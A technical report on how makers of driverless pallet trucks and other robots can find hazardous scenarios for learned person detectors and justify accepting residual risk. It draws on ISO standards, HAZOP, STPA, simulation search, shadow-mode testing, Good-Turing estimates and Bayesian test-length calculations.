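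The driving tests covered 25 situations with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. The car braked at the first opportunity every time but still hit the pedestrian in two tests. In one of the two, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car had barely slowed from 16 m/s when it hit them. Both collisions would have counted as successes in a test of the detector alone.

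SMIRK runs only in the simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian. Its requirements cover only upright people, so they would exclude the crouching worker. The simulated world also contains almost nothing that a detector could mistake for a person. The developers state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. SMIRK is useful to a robot maker because its developers published the chain from requirement to data to test in enough detail for an outsider to find the mismatch between 1% and 3%.

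### Requirements and evidence for the trained part

Abbaspour and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds a procedure for the trained model and its data. It applies when an AI model can contribute to a safety risk, and it complements ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. The developer turns the findings of the SOTIF analysis into requirements for the model, using properties such as robustness, reliability and equal performance across conditions. The developer must be able to trace each of these requirements to requirements for the dataset, and back. The developer tests the model on its own, then together with the software before and after it, and finally in the whole vehicle. A modified model needs new approval before release.

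The SOTIF analysis for the pallet truck would show that the detector misses crouching people. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the maker might then require a miss rate for crouching people no more than twice that for standing people, and specify how many images of crouching people the training and test sets must contain. An auditor could trace the accident scenario to the images.

A high required percentage of correct classifications can still allow many errors when a system makes decisions several times a second. In a proof-of-concept example of hands-off driving, Abbaspour and colleagues apply the procedure to the road check. They require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, which another of their requirements implies, ten hours contain 180,000 classifications. The first limit would allow 1,800 errors and the second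 only one.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to road vehicles, so a robot maker can use its procedure but cannot claim compliance with a machinery standard on that basis. According to Kurzidem and colleagues, the most promising general document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development.

Burton addresses the question of which evidence such an argument needs. He starts from a contract: whenever the surroundings meet stated assumptions, the output must meet stated guarantees. For a pedestrian detector, the guarantee might be that it finds every pedestrian within a critical range at least once in any sequence of *N* images. Nobody can test every possible image, so the developer has to infer the failure rate from four kinds of evidence:

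- **Measured failure rate.** The developer divides the number of failed tests by the number of tests that meet the assumptions.
- **Analysis of the model's weaknesses.** This covers how errors cluster, which conditions trigger them and how small changes affect the output.
- **Measures during operation.** The developer determines what share of dangerous errors other sensors or checks catch.
- **Measures during design.** These include better training data, a more suitable model or a narrower range of permitted conditions.

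The measured failure rate gives every test equal weight, so it equals the failure rate in use only if the tests resemble real working conditions. The Fraunhofer test set doesn't resemble them because it contains many difficult cases. The maker can correct for this if an analysis of the model's weaknesses shows how often the model misses each kind of person, and if the maker knows how often each kind appears in use.

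The third kind of evidence has to come from the same encounters as the first, because sensors can fail together. Burton notes that software can often filter out false detections, but some missed people may leave nothing for a later check to detect. Reducing misses therefore depends more on training data and design.

The model is a framework with no test results of its own. Burton acknowledges that research had not yet produced a convincing consensus on whether learned systems can meet the safety requirements of modern automated systems. His main contribution is showing what each measurement is for. For example, a robustness score counts as evidence only if the developer can connect it to fewer dangerous failures.

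### Independent results and vendors' claims

Recent trials in real or realistic surroundings seldom report how often a robot fails to detect people. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot workstation in a working factory, where a neural network uses 3D measurements to estimate whether anything occupies the space around the table. The robot stops if something enters the inner zone and slows to 70% of normal speed if something enters the outer zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers that distance in less than 0.4 seconds. The monitor intervened repeatedly as workers loaded and unloaded material, but those interventions don't show how often it missed someone. The researchers call the system a prototype and do not claim certification.

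The design has an advantage over the pallet truck's camera because a network that looks for any object in a zone does not need to recognise a crouching person as a person. It can still miss him. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports a similar failure in tests of service robots, where visual detection failed on the thin leg of a charcoal grill during a park-cleaning trial. In a mock library, a Pepper robot detected most objects, but its camera had no safety rating. The testers therefore treated its collision avoidance as an ordinary function and relied on its safety-rated bumpers for protection.

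None of these studies gives a miss rate for a detector built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Such training might reduce failures on unusual clothes and postures, but the maker would have to show this in the same encounter tests.

The weight of a vendor's claim depends on what someone assessed. NVIDIA advertises a design for automated trailer loading in which fixed cameras form a virtual fence, and says that the testing company TÜV Rheinland successfully inspected the safety concept. Inspecting a concept does not establish the miss rate of a finished product. LUIS, which sells AI cameras for mobile machines, describes the communication between camera and vehicle as functionally safe, but if the detector misses a person, a safe connection will still transmit that wrong result. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a project page about another camera-based prototype, says that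 the system "reliably detects people", but an institute's description of its own project is weaker evidence than the counts in its white paper.

Some 3D sensors that detect whether something is in a zone are certified. Robotics and Automation News (2023) reported on SICK's safeVisionary2, a time-of-flight camera for applications up to PL c with a safety range of 2 m. *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (Vision Systems Design, 2026), a company press release, describes a time-of-flight system that slows and stops robot arms. *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* (New Equipment Digest) covers an ultrasonic sensor certified for PL d in June 2026. The "First" in that title is hard to reconcile with SICK's earlier product.

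These certificates aren't evidence for a learned person detector, because the sensors do a different job. The sensors may still help the pallet truck's maker. The truck stops within 1.05 m, so a 2 m range could be enough to protect a worker who leans out above the scanner's plane, even if no software recognises him. ISO 3691-4 requires PL d for detecting people, so a PL c camera can't be the only protection. A PL d sensor could meet that requirement, but the maker would still have to test it with crouching people in their work clothes.

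## How can hazardous scenarios be found before release?

The pallet truck's maker can look for hazardous scenarios before release by analysing the design on paper, testing combinations of conditions, searching in simulation, and running the detector during real work without letting it control the truck. Only some of these methods can find conditions nobody has thought of.

### Listed and unlisted conditions

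The maker may list steam from a floor cleaner as a condition before anyone has measured how often the camera misses a person in steam. This is a known uncertainty, and ISO calls the steam a "potential triggering condition" until someone establishes that it can set off the dangerous reaction. The maker can resolve the uncertainty by running enough test encounters with a steam generator.

The technician who leans head first out of the lowest shelf of a rack is a different problem because this scenario is not on the list. No test plan includes it, and no blank cell in a table shows that it is missing. A maker could measure the effect of all 14 optical conditions in the earlier catalogue and still learn nothing about it.

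| Technique | What the maker does | Measures listed conditions? | Finds unlisted conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideword analysis | Applies prompts such as "no" or "late" to each step of perception | No | Yes, if the team can imagine them |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Works back from an injury to the commands that could cause it | No | Yes, especially in how truck and site interact |
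| Combinatorial testing | Tests selected combinations of listed values | Yes | Only new combinations |
| Simulation with search | Has software change the scene until the robot fails | Partly | Only what the simulator can represent |
| Staged trials | Puts dummies or volunteers in front of the truck | Yes | Some, if volunteers choose how to do a task |
| Silent running | Runs the detector in real work with the brakes disconnected from it | Common ones | Yes, if something else records the people it misses |

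### Guideword analysis

Engineers developed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) in the 1970s for chemical plants. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) sets out the steps. The team divides the system into nodes, each with one function, and lists the attributes of each node. It then combines every attribute with short guide words to suggest deviations from the design intent. For the truck, part of the result might look like this:

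| Node and attribute | Guide word | Deviation | Possible triggering condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, brightness | More | Part of the image is overexposed | Low sun through a dock door |
| Detector, list of people | No | The list is empty although someone is there | Worker crouching on a pallet |
| Detector, list of people | Part of | One of two people is missing | Technician kneeling behind a standing colleague |
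| Detector, position | Other than | The person is placed too far away | Pallet hiding the person's feet |
| Software, braking request | Late | Braking starts after three detections in a row | Person stepping out from behind a rack |

A HAZOP prompt can lead a team to a scenario that was not on its list, such as a kneeling technician. But HAZOP is based on the assumption that problems arise only from deviations from the intent. If the team writes that the detector should mark "standing and walking people", failing to detect the kneeling technician is not a deviation, so the analysis misses that scenario.

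The standard guide words also need adapting. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), a road study, found no guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) describes an adaptation of the guide-word method to computer vision that produced a catalogue of critical situations. A maker could compare its test images with such a catalogue to find situations the images don't cover.

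*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the method's success depends greatly on the analysts, and that the number of deviations can grow very quickly. For example, suppose an analysis has five nodes with four attributes each and eight guide words. That gives 160 deviations, which a team can discuss in a few days, but 12,720 pairs of deviations. Pairs matter because some accidents need two weaknesses at once, as the accident with the crouching worker did, with one in the scanner and one in the detector.

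### From an unsafe command to its triggers

STPA, which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the other end. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), it looks for unsafe interactions between components that work correctly, where older methods looked for isolated component failures. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives four steps, applied here to the truck:

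1. **Define the purpose.** The loss to prevent is injury to a person. The hazard is a truck that keeps moving towards someone in its path.
2. **Model the control structure.** The truck's software commands the motor and brakes and receives feedback from the scanner, the detector and the wheels. Above it, fleet control assigns routes, and the warehouse company sets site rules.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The team asks how each command could lead to the hazard.
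4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The team asks why each unsafe action might happen.

In the third step, a command can be unsafe in four ways. For "brake", these are:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The truck does not brake with a person in its path |
| Given, but harmful | The truck brakes hard and a tall load falls on someone |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The truck brakes when the person is already within its stopping distance |
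| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The truck drives off while someone is still bending under its load |

The last row resembles the death in Washington State, where the forklift resumed work once its sensors were clear.

The fourth step traces "does not brake with a person in its path" to its causes. The software may wrongly treat the aisle as clear because the scanner registers clear floor and the detector returns an empty list. For both to happen, the person's feet must be outside the path, the head and chest must be above the scanner's plane, and the posture must be rare in the training images. A worker who leans out from a pallet meets all three conditions. The team can then ask why the worker was there, which leads to the separate labelling bench as a remedy alongside better sensors.

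Alternatively, the software may perceive the scene correctly and still not brake. Suppose it discards detections where the map shows racking, to avoid needless stops. The team then has to ask who could be both inside a rack and in the truck's path, and would quickly identify the technician on the lowest shelf. Third, the software may brake, but a newly coated floor may be too slippery for the truck to stop in time.

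ISO includes the STPA handbook in its bibliography. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German-language road study, used STPA to find triggering conditions. It notes that much depends on the third step, because analysts derive the unsafe actions directly from the hazard and the control structure. An action they omit there never reaches the fourth step. The study also attributes the large number of loss scenarios to the many types of cause that STPA distinguishes. STPA does not provide miss rates, so the maker still has to test what the analysis finds.

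### Combinations of listed conditions

Suppose the maker lists six postures, five types of clothing, four light levels, four backgrounds, three distances and three degrees of concealment. These make 4,320 combinations, too many to stage. Combinatorial testing selects a smaller set in which every pair of values occurs together at least once, as SMIRK's developers did for their driving tests. Posture and clothing alone make 30 pairs, and each test covers only one of them, so the maker needs at least 30 tests.

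Thirty tests can easily miss a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of posture, clothing and light, because they cover at most a quarter of the 120 possible combinations. The choice of values for each condition matters even more, because a list of six postures omits any that nobody thought to include. Patel and colleagues note that a combinatorial method for automated driving depends on expert knowledge in the same way.

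Such tests show which combinations fail, but not how often those combinations occur. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that even for roads, which have crash records and weather archives, estimating how often triggering conditions occur requires new kinds of statistics. The conditions are also correlated. In a warehouse, for example, bulky coats and dim light both become more common in winter.

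Repeating each test helps find failures that are partly random. In *RoboVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) simulated a small wheeled robot in five indoor environments. They varied its routes, sensor noise, software settings and obstacles to produce 5,480 configurations, and planned 20 runs of each. A computing cluster simulated about 1,800 hours of driving in seven hours.

In the safety tests, the robot came too close to an obstacle in 10,065 of 25,966 runs. About 94% of these failures were in configurations that failed every time, so a single run of each would have revealed them. A separate set of tests degraded the sensor data and measured the error in the robot's estimate of its own position. In those tests, only 33% of failures came from configurations that failed every time. A configuration that fails in 5% of runs on average has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs.

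The failure rate provides little evidence about collisions with people, because the obstacles were boxes and a run could count as a failure without any contact. The analysis also excludes runs that failed at startup, which may explain why it covers far fewer than the 37,440 safety runs planned. The locations of the failures are more useful to the truck's maker. Failures clustered at corners, at doorways and near walls, and were rare in open areas.

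### Simulation with search

Search software uses the result of each simulation to make the next one harder. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) worked with ANYbotics to test its four-legged inspection robot this way. They began with five simple scenes, such as a corridor or two boxes. The software moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible.

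The search produced 429 tests. An experimental navigation program reached its goal in 40.3% of them, and a separate safety function stopped the robot in 42.2%. A newer program reached its goal in 71.2% of the same tests, with safety stops in 7.7%. When the team ran a new search against the newer program, safety stops rose to 11.1%. In one of the five scenes, they rose from 0% to 8.3%. Old tests can miss the weaknesses of new software, so the pallet truck's maker should repeat the search after retraining the detector.

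ANYbotics then used the tool for six months. All eight engineers surveyed rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, although only three had used it directly. One reported seeing only failures that had already appeared in the tool's tests. However, Khatiri and colleagues also report that engineers first found two new types of failure in field tests of the released software, then used the tool to generate tests for them. All the obstacles were stationary. The numerical results from these six months are confidential.

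A search can also vary what people do. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, put a simulated worker into six robot workplaces, each with one deliberate flaw designed by someone who had not helped develop the method. In one, a pressure-sensitive mat in front of the robot was too narrow, so a worker could walk round it and reach behind the fence. At each of eight steps, the worker could combine one of six ways of walking with one of six upper-body postures, which allows almost 3 trillion sequences. The software rewarded dangerous situations and tried at most 320 sequences per run. It missed the flaw in one of 60 runs, where it settled on a milder collision, while random sequences missed it in seven of 60.

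A guided search does not always find more hazards than a random one. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021), a simulated worker shared a cell with a robot arm and a driverless vehicle. The worker had four possible actions for each of six steps, and 266 of the 4,096 resulting sequences were physically possible. With 500 simulations, a guided search found 34 hazardous sequences on average and a random search found 26.7. With 300 simulations, the guided search averaged 16.9 and the random search 17.2. Real workers often stray from the usual walking path, but the simulated worker could not.

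Another method, which needs fewer resources, is to generate random scenes and check that the robot always obeys a given rule. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, describes its use with virtual crop fields, where it exposed navigation failures in an agricultural robot. For the pallet truck, the rule might be never to exceed 0.3 m/s within a metre of a person.

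None of these studies tested a learned person detector. Such a test would need realistic images of people. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches* warns that artificial images that look realistic to a human can still differ from real ones in ways that make the test results meaningless. The maker would have to show that the detector misses about the same people in artificial images as in real ones. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) concludes that physical sensor tests remain essential for road driving, because it is hard to simulate how sensors interact with their surroundings.

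### Staged trials and silent running

In a staged trial, testers can place standing or crouching dummies where a person would be in danger. But a learned detector may respond differently to a plastic face or stiff clothes than to a real person. The maker can check this by photographing dummies and volunteers in the same postures and comparing the detector's miss rates.

The maker can use the truck's camera to record volunteers working behind a barrier, then calculate whether the truck would have stopped. Asking the volunteers to crouch tests a listed condition, while asking them to pick up 50 dropped labels however they like may produce postures that nobody listed.

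The clearest published procedure for choosing which scenes to stage comes from road driving. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) describes extracting scenarios from recorded driving and deliberately sampling extreme values, first in simulation and then in a smaller number of physical tests. A warehouse could record how far ahead of a truck people step out and stage the shortest distances. This method finds extreme values of quantities someone chose to record, but it doesn't identify new quantities to record.

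In silent running, which car makers call shadow mode, the detector processes images during real work but does not control the brakes. The maker could mount the camera on forklifts with human drivers, or on driverless trucks that existing safeguards already protect. At four encounters per truck per hour, the fleet of 40 would record 10,000 encounters in less than five days. At an illustrative rate of one crouching person per 1,000 truck-hours, only two or three of these encounters would involve crouching.

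Misses are hard to recognise. If the maker saves only the moments when the scanner and the detector disagree, it will have no record of a worker whom both miss. The maker therefore needs a separate reference, such as ceiling cameras or people who review a random sample of the recordings. Misses that no listed condition explains deserve the closest attention. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) treats more unexplained anomalies than chance would produce as a sign of a new triggering condition.

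### Estimating what remains unseen

After silent running, the maker can sort the 10,000 encounters into types, such as "person pushing a hand truck" or "person kneeling to tie a shoe". Suppose that 12 types occur exactly once (illustrative). The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is

*P* ≈ *M*₁ / *n* = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

where *M*₁ is the number of types seen once and *n* the number of encounters. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to the work of Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

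Of the 10,000 encounters, 12 are of a type that doesn't occur among the other 9,999, so an encounter picked at random has a 0.12% chance of being the only one of its type. If the order of encounters carries no information, the next encounter has about the same chance of being a new type. The fleet has about 2,200 encounters a day, so it would initially meet a new type two or three times a day.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

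- **Independent encounters.** If one worker ties the same shoe in front of two trucks, a type that should count once counts twice, and the estimate comes out too low.
- **Sensible types.** If the only types are "standing" and "not standing", none will occur just once and the estimate is zero. If every detail counts, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%.
- **A complete record.** People whom no sensor or reviewer noticed are missing from the count.
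- **A stable site.** The encounters must be a random sample from one unchanging mix of types.

The last assumption fails when a site changes over time. Suppose the maker collects the data in September, and by December 2% of encounters involve seasonal staff in coats that nobody wore before. The true chance of encountering a new type is then at least 2%, about 17 times the estimate, and this could not be detected from the September data. The maker should calculate the figure separately for each site, shift and season, and discard it after any major change.

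A type seen once or twice is hardly better understood than one never seen, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions with too few observations for reliable performance. As an illustration, if eight types occurred twice and five occurred three times, the standard Good-Turing formulas give a chance of (12 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 5) / 10,000, or 0.43%, that the next encounter belongs to a type seen at most twice so far.

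### The heavy-tail objection

The estimate measures how often new types occur, but not their number or how dangerous they are. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that the many existing results on this problem apply only to the total probability of everything unseen. The same total could come from a dozen types or thousands.

How well finding and fixing scenarios works depends partly on how many types of triggering event there are. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that triggering events may have a heavy-tailed distribution, with many types that are each very rare but together make up much of the risk. Finding enough of them to be confident of safety could then be too expensive, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

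Two hypothetical warehouses with the same total risk show the effect. In both, the trucks fail to stop for a person once in 100,000 hours, four times the tolerable rate. The maker records failures for 1.2 million hours and then fixes every type it has found. All figures are illustrative averages.

| | 10 hidden types | 10,000 hidden types |
|---|---|---|
| Failures from each type | 1 per million hours | 1 per billion hours |
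| Failures recorded | 12 | 12 |
| Types found | 7 | 12 |
| Risk removed by fixing them | 70% | 0.12% |

The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish the two warehouses if the maker applies it to failures instead of encounters. With ten hidden types, three or four of the 12 failures would be of types seen once, so about 30% of future failures would be expected to be of new types. With 10,000 hidden types, nearly all of them would be. But recording 12 failures would take 1.2 million hours, or six years of fleet operation. A six-month trial would record about one failure, too few to tell the warehouses apart.

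One reply is that a long enough test puts an upper bound on the combined risk from all scenario types, found or not, but such a test takes years. Another is that rare types often share a cause, so training on low postures might fix hundreds of them at once. With a learned detector, developers would have to test whether it does.

A stronger reply is to use measures that work without recognising the scenario, such as the chest-height scanner and the lower speed. A warehouse can also reduce the number of rare scenarios by keeping visitors out and moving labelling to a bench, whereas a city cannot control its streets this way. *Positive Trust Balance* considers both repeated improvement and monitoring after release essential. The objection defeats any claim that a catalogue of scenarios is complete, but a maker can still reduce the risk from the scenarios it misses.

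## How can residual risk be accepted without fleet-scale statistics?

A robot maker can seldom prove a low accident rate by running robots and counting accidents, because a small fleet would need decades. The maker can still justify a release by staging the rare encounters that matter, combining the results with earlier evidence, releasing the robots in steps, and limiting the harm when one fails to stop. Each of these methods reduces the hours of operation needed by relying on assumptions that somebody has to justify.

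### Road statistics and robot statistics

Car makers can derive an acceptance criterion from accident databases, and ISO lists several for Great Britain, Germany, the United States and Europe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the 2013 US figure for human drivers, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. At the time of the paper, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles.

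A comparable rate for robots requires counts of injuries and of the hours robots have worked near people. Injuries are hard to count because, as Schoonover and colleagues found, the United States had no standard codes for robot-related injuries. Sales figures are a poor substitute for hours, because a welding robot behind a fence is rarely near people, while a pallet truck in a busy aisle is near them all day. Pooling data from a cold store, a food factory and a parts warehouse would enlarge the sample but average out the differences between the sites.

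The pallet truck's maker therefore took its benchmark from human-driven forklifts, which had ten collisions in 20 million hours (all figures for the trucks are illustrative). Ten is so few that forklifts with a long-run average of only 5.4 collisions over that period could have had ten by chance. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the annex to ISO 21448 suggests using the lower bound on the number of accidents for a worst-case estimate. Using 5.4 instead of ten would tighten the criterion from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour and lengthen the test needed to demonstrate it from 30 to 55 years of fleet operation.

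### What a test without failures can show

The calculation in the ISO 21448 annex gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the hourly failure rate after *n* hours without a failure. This "rule of three" also holds for *n* independent demands. If the truck may fail to stop for a person at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour, the upper end of the PL d band, the maker needs 3 million hours without a failure. A fleet that works 200,000 hours a year would take 15 years to reach that total. The table shows how the required hours change with the confidence level and when the test allows one failure.

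| Confidence | No failure allowed | One failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.1 million hours (5.5 years) | 2.3 million hours (12 years) |
| 95% | 3.0 million hours (15 years) | 4.7 million hours (24 years) |
| 99% | 4.6 million hours (23 years) | 6.6 million hours (33 years) |

The maker has to choose the confidence level before the test starts. Betschinske and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 doesn't set one, and that its worked example uses 67%. Lowering the level from 95% to 67% would shorten the fleet's test by more than nine years without making any truck safer. Betschinske and colleagues warn that others may interpret an unjustified reduction as negligence.

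A truck right at the limit would pass a test at 95% confidence one time in 20. This does not mean that a truck that passes has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. If most of the designs that enter the test are bad, many of those that pass could be bad too, so what the maker knew about the design before the test also matters.

### Splitting the risk by demand

The maker can shorten the test by treating the demands that only the camera can handle separately, as in the earlier calculation for crouching workers. Take the truck with its original single scanner, and suppose it has to stop for somebody once an hour. In one of every 100 demands the person is outside the scanner's plane, for example crouching on a pallet or leaning out of a rack, and only the camera can detect them. The camera may then miss at most

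10⁻⁶ / (1 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁴

or one in 10,000 of these people. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent encounters without a miss would demonstrate this.

The saving comes entirely from staging the encounters. In ordinary operation, somebody appears outside the plane once in 100 truck-hours, so waiting for 30,000 encounters would take 3 million hours, the same as before. A test team that stages 200 encounters a day can complete them in 150 days.

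A real target would be stricter, because the allowance must also cover the scanner and the brakes. The maker also has to show that the share outside the plane is at most 1%. If it observes 10,000 demands and finds 80 people outside the plane, the 95% upper limit is just under 1%. The scanner cannot count these people because it does not detect them, so the maker needs ceiling cameras or human observers.

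The records also have to separate misses from needless stops, which a truck that logs only "detector error" would not do. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record that a classifier was wrong but not in which direction, and found that even deliberately cautious use of them can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

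### Correlated encounters and shared weaknesses

The 30,000 encounters might come from 50 volunteers who each crouch in front of the truck 600 times. If the detector always misses certain people in certain clothes and never misses the others, the test has produced only 50 independent results. The upper bound on the miss rate is then about 6%, which corresponds to 6 × 10⁻⁴ failures to stop per hour, 600 times the limit.

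Real correlations are weaker, but they still reduce the effective number of encounters. A common approximation divides the actual number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of encounters per volunteer and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same volunteer. If *ρ* is 0.05, the 30,000 encounters are equivalent to about 970 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.3% instead of 0.01%. Recruiting more people in more kinds of clothing helps far more than repeating the test with the same 50.

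Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* why failures cluster. The inputs that make a program fail tend to be close together, and a system's surroundings change gradually, so the system can drift into a region of failing inputs and stay there for a while. For example, a truck that follows a kneeling technician along an aisle would have several encounters in the same region.

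The split also depends on the scanner protecting everyone within its plane. In the earlier example of steam, the scanner missed one person in ten and the camera one in two. If only one demand in 10,000 happens in steam, both sensors miss the same person 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, five times the limit. The staged encounters would not reveal this, because they test the camera in clear air with people whom the scanner was never expected to detect.

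ISO's annex allows separate targets for redundant channels only if an analysis shows that the channels do not fail for the same reasons. Betschinske and colleagues mention the beta-binomial statistical model, which accounts for dependence between sensor errors. The model still needs data from joint tests of both sensors.

### Combining a test with prior evidence

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor states how probable each possible failure rate is before the test and updates these probabilities with the result. Few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and when a test has no failures, the answer depends heavily on which distribution they choose. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some goal *ε*. The method then finds the distribution consistent with this statement that gives the least favourable result.

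Zhao and colleagues prove that for a test without failures, this worst case has only two possible rates. Either the truck just reaches the goal, with probability *θ*, or its rate is right at the limit *L*, with probability 1 − *θ*. A rate right at the limit is the worst case because it is the unacceptable rate most likely to survive a long test. After *T* hours without a failure, the confidence that the truck meets the limit is at least

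*θ*e^(−*εT*) / (*θ*e^(−*εT*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*LT*))

Suppose the maker adds a certified 3D zone sensor and sets a goal of 10⁻⁷ failures to stop per hour, ten times stricter than the limit of 10⁻⁶. The table shows how many failure-free hours the maker then needs for 95% confidence that the limit is met.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Hours without a failure | Fleet operation |
|---|---|---|
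| 10% | 5.7 million | 29 years |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 16 years |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 9 years |
| 90% | 0.83 million | 4 years |
| 95% | None | None |

With 90% prior confidence, the maker needs little more than a quarter of the ordinary test's 3 million hours. With weak prior confidence, it needs more than 3 million. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. The required distance fell from 275 million miles to 69 million with 90% prior confidence in a goal 100 times better than human drivers, and rose to 476 million with 10% confidence. The method also works for staged encounters. A maker with 90% prior confidence that the camera misses at most one person in 100,000 would need 8,300 encounters instead of 30,000.

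Zhao and colleagues give an example for industrial and agricultural vehicles with a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and a limit of 10⁻³, which requires fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles. This is feasible, since the pallet truck would cover 1,000 miles in about 300 hours at top speed, but the limit is too lax for protecting people.

The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. An assessor who claims 95% confidence beforehand needs no test at all, so a maker under pressure has a strong reason to inflate that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar past systems, with similar verification, that turned out to be as safe as intended. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives development to SIL 3 under IEC 61508 as possible support. Both kinds of evidence suit the zone sensor better than the learned detector,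 because verification methods for conventional components have a long record. If the maker uses the staged encounters to support its prior confidence, it can't count them again as test results.

Betschinske and colleagues are more sceptical of Bayesian methods in general. They conclude that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test, and that there is no standard method for turning experience with earlier systems into a prior distribution. Until there is, they recommend treating all rates as equally likely, which gives the same 3 million hours. Conservative Bayesian inference answers part of this criticism because the assessor has to defend only one figure instead of a full distribution, but that figure still needs a source.

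Test results may also not be independent, so Salako and Zhao extended the method to allow for correlation between them. They found that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, a long run of successes eventually lowers it. In some cases, a test with no failures gives less confidence than one with a few. This is because a perfect record can come from a reliable system or from one that kept encountering easy inputs, and a few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely.

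### Moving to another site

Most robot makers collect their evidence at several sites. Suppose the fleet has completed its 830,000 hours in one warehouse, and the maker wants to make the same claim for a cold store. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for this case, which uses the assessor's confidence that the new site is no more dangerous than the old one.

If the maker is certain that the cold store is no worse than the first warehouse, the old hours count in full and it needs no new ones. With 99% confidence, it needs 240,000 failure-free hours in the cold store, which would take a fleet of the same size a little over a year. With 80% confidence, it needs 2.2 million hours, or 11 years. That is more than the first warehouse required, because 80% confidence that the cold store is no worse is a weaker starting point than 90% confidence in the goal itself. The same formula applies to new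 software versions, so the old record counts for a retrained detector only as far as the maker can show that it is no worse than the previous version.

### When the test ends in a failure

If the robot failed to stop for a person, the test would end, and the maker would look for the cause and correct it. The obvious next step would be to start again from zero and test for another 3 million hours.

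*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) treats the choice of test length as a Bayesian problem, and ISO 21448 takes its formula for test length from this paper. The model assumes that failures occur randomly at a constant average rate, and it updates the probability of each possible rate after each test result. If all rates are equally likely beforehand and the repair is not assumed to lower the failure rate, one failure raises the total required to 4.7 million hours.

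| First failure after | Further hours needed if the failure counts | Further hours if the test restarts from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million hours | 4.2 million | 3.0 million |
| 2.9 million hours | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Restarting the hour count after a failure discards the failure along with the earlier hours, so it is too lenient when the failure came early. Giving no credit for the repair is harsh if someone has corrected a reversed comparison in the code. It is more reasonable after retraining, which may fix detection of one posture and worsen detection of another.

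Alternatively, sequential testing lets the maker check the result continuously and carry on after a failure without restarting, which Betschinske and colleagues consider its main advantage. But it hardly shortens the test in the best case. For it to finish sooner than the ordinary test at 99% confidence, its designers would have to accept that it would fail more than nine in ten trucks that are better than required.

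### Releasing the robots in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about a vehicle's safety, but that uncertainty is an argument against large-scale use. A common response is to start with a few vehicles and add more as evidence of their safety grows.

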